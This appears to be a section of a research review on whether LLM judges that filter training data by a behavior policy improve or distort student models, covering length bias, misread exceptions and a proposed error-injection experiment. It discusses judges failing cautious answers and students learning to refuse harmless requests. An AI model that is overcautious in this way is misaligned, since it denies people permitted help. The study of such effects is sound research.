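The most direct way to measure a filter's value is to train one student on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. Few researchers have done this for a judge that applies a behavior policy. Wang and colleagues removed several parts of SpecAlign one at a time, but they did not remove the judge.

The only direct comparison of training with and without filtering comes from williawa's personal experiments, described in a forum comment on deliberative alignment. In these experiments, unfiltered completions mentioned relevant parts of the specification 80% to 90% of the time, and a student trained on them did about the same. Filtering made a difference when students trained on single exchanges had to handle longer conversations. Without filtering, the student mentioned the specification about 50% of the time when it was relevant, compared with about 90% with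 filtering. williawa concludes that filtering makes the method more reliable but isn't essential.

The comment gives no models, sample sizes or data, so these are rough recollections. They also measure whether the student mentions the rules, and a student can cite a clause and still misapply its exception. But the pattern is plausible. A filter might help little on cases like those in the training data and more on unfamiliar ones. If so, a developer who tests only familiar cases would underestimate the filter's effect.

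*From Procedures to Permissions* and *STAR-1* both compared a judge's selection with a weaker selection of the same size, and students trained on the judge's selection did better. Matching the sizes makes these comparisons fairer in one respect than comparisons with an unfiltered dataset, which is larger. The results show that the judges' scores were useful overall, but measuring how much the judges' mistakes hurt the students would require a third student trained on examples selected with gold labels.

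Improvement after training is also weak evidence that the judge's verdicts were right. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work in which random rewards produced large gains on a math benchmark because of a quirk in the training algorithm. A comparison with random selection or random rewards can help show whether the judge's verdicts contributed to the improvement.

### From a judging error to the student's behavior

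No single experiment traces a judge's error in applying a policy through to the student's behavior. The table shows which steps researchers have measured in separate experiments.

| Judge's error | Judges make it | It skews the training data | The student learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoring long answers | Measured | Measured | Partly measured |
| Failing cautious but compliant answers | Measured | Inferred | Partly measured |
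| Misreading a carve-out | Measured | Inferred | Inferred |

The evidence is most complete for length bias. Experiments with padded answers show this bias in judges, and judges choose much longer responses more often than people do, so their labels will also favor longer responses. The flipped-label experiment shows that errors tied to length can ruin what a model learns from preference data, but it measured how the model ranked responses and did not measure how long its own answers became.

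The small safety judges in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* often gave failing grades to careful answers. Filtering a dataset with such judges might make a student model overcautious, but their effect on the dataset is an inference. Experiments that changed the data for other reasons give some support for the last step, from the dataset to the student. In *STAR-1* and in OpenAI's work on Rule Based Rewards, students refused fewer harmless requests once the researchers added a kind of example that had been missing. SpecAlign's students became less overcautious, so using a model judge doesn't inevitably make students more so.

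For carve-outs, experiments have measured the judges' errors but not whether those errors reach the student. Judges change their verdicts when an exception moves, deny exemptions that apply, and, as Liao and colleagues found, usually become more lenient about a rule when they read it as part of a larger set. The error rates imply that such mistakes will concentrate on particular clauses in the training data. The idea that a student would then learn the misreading is an inference from experiments with arithmetic problems and length-dependent flips, where consistent errors did far more harm than scattered ones. The student might not learn the misreading, either because its earlier training taught it something about prescriptions or because it sees too few examples of the exception to learn a new rule.

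A fairly small experiment could measure how judging errors affect the student model. Researchers would take a dataset with gold labels and make two versions with the same number of wrong labels. They would scatter the errors across the whole policy in one version and put them all on the dose exception in the other, as if a judge had misread it. They would then train several students on each version and test them on new questions about prescribed doses. People who know the exception's intended meaning would grade the answers. Repeating this with 5, 20 and 100 wrong labels would show how many it takes for the student to adopt the wrong rule.
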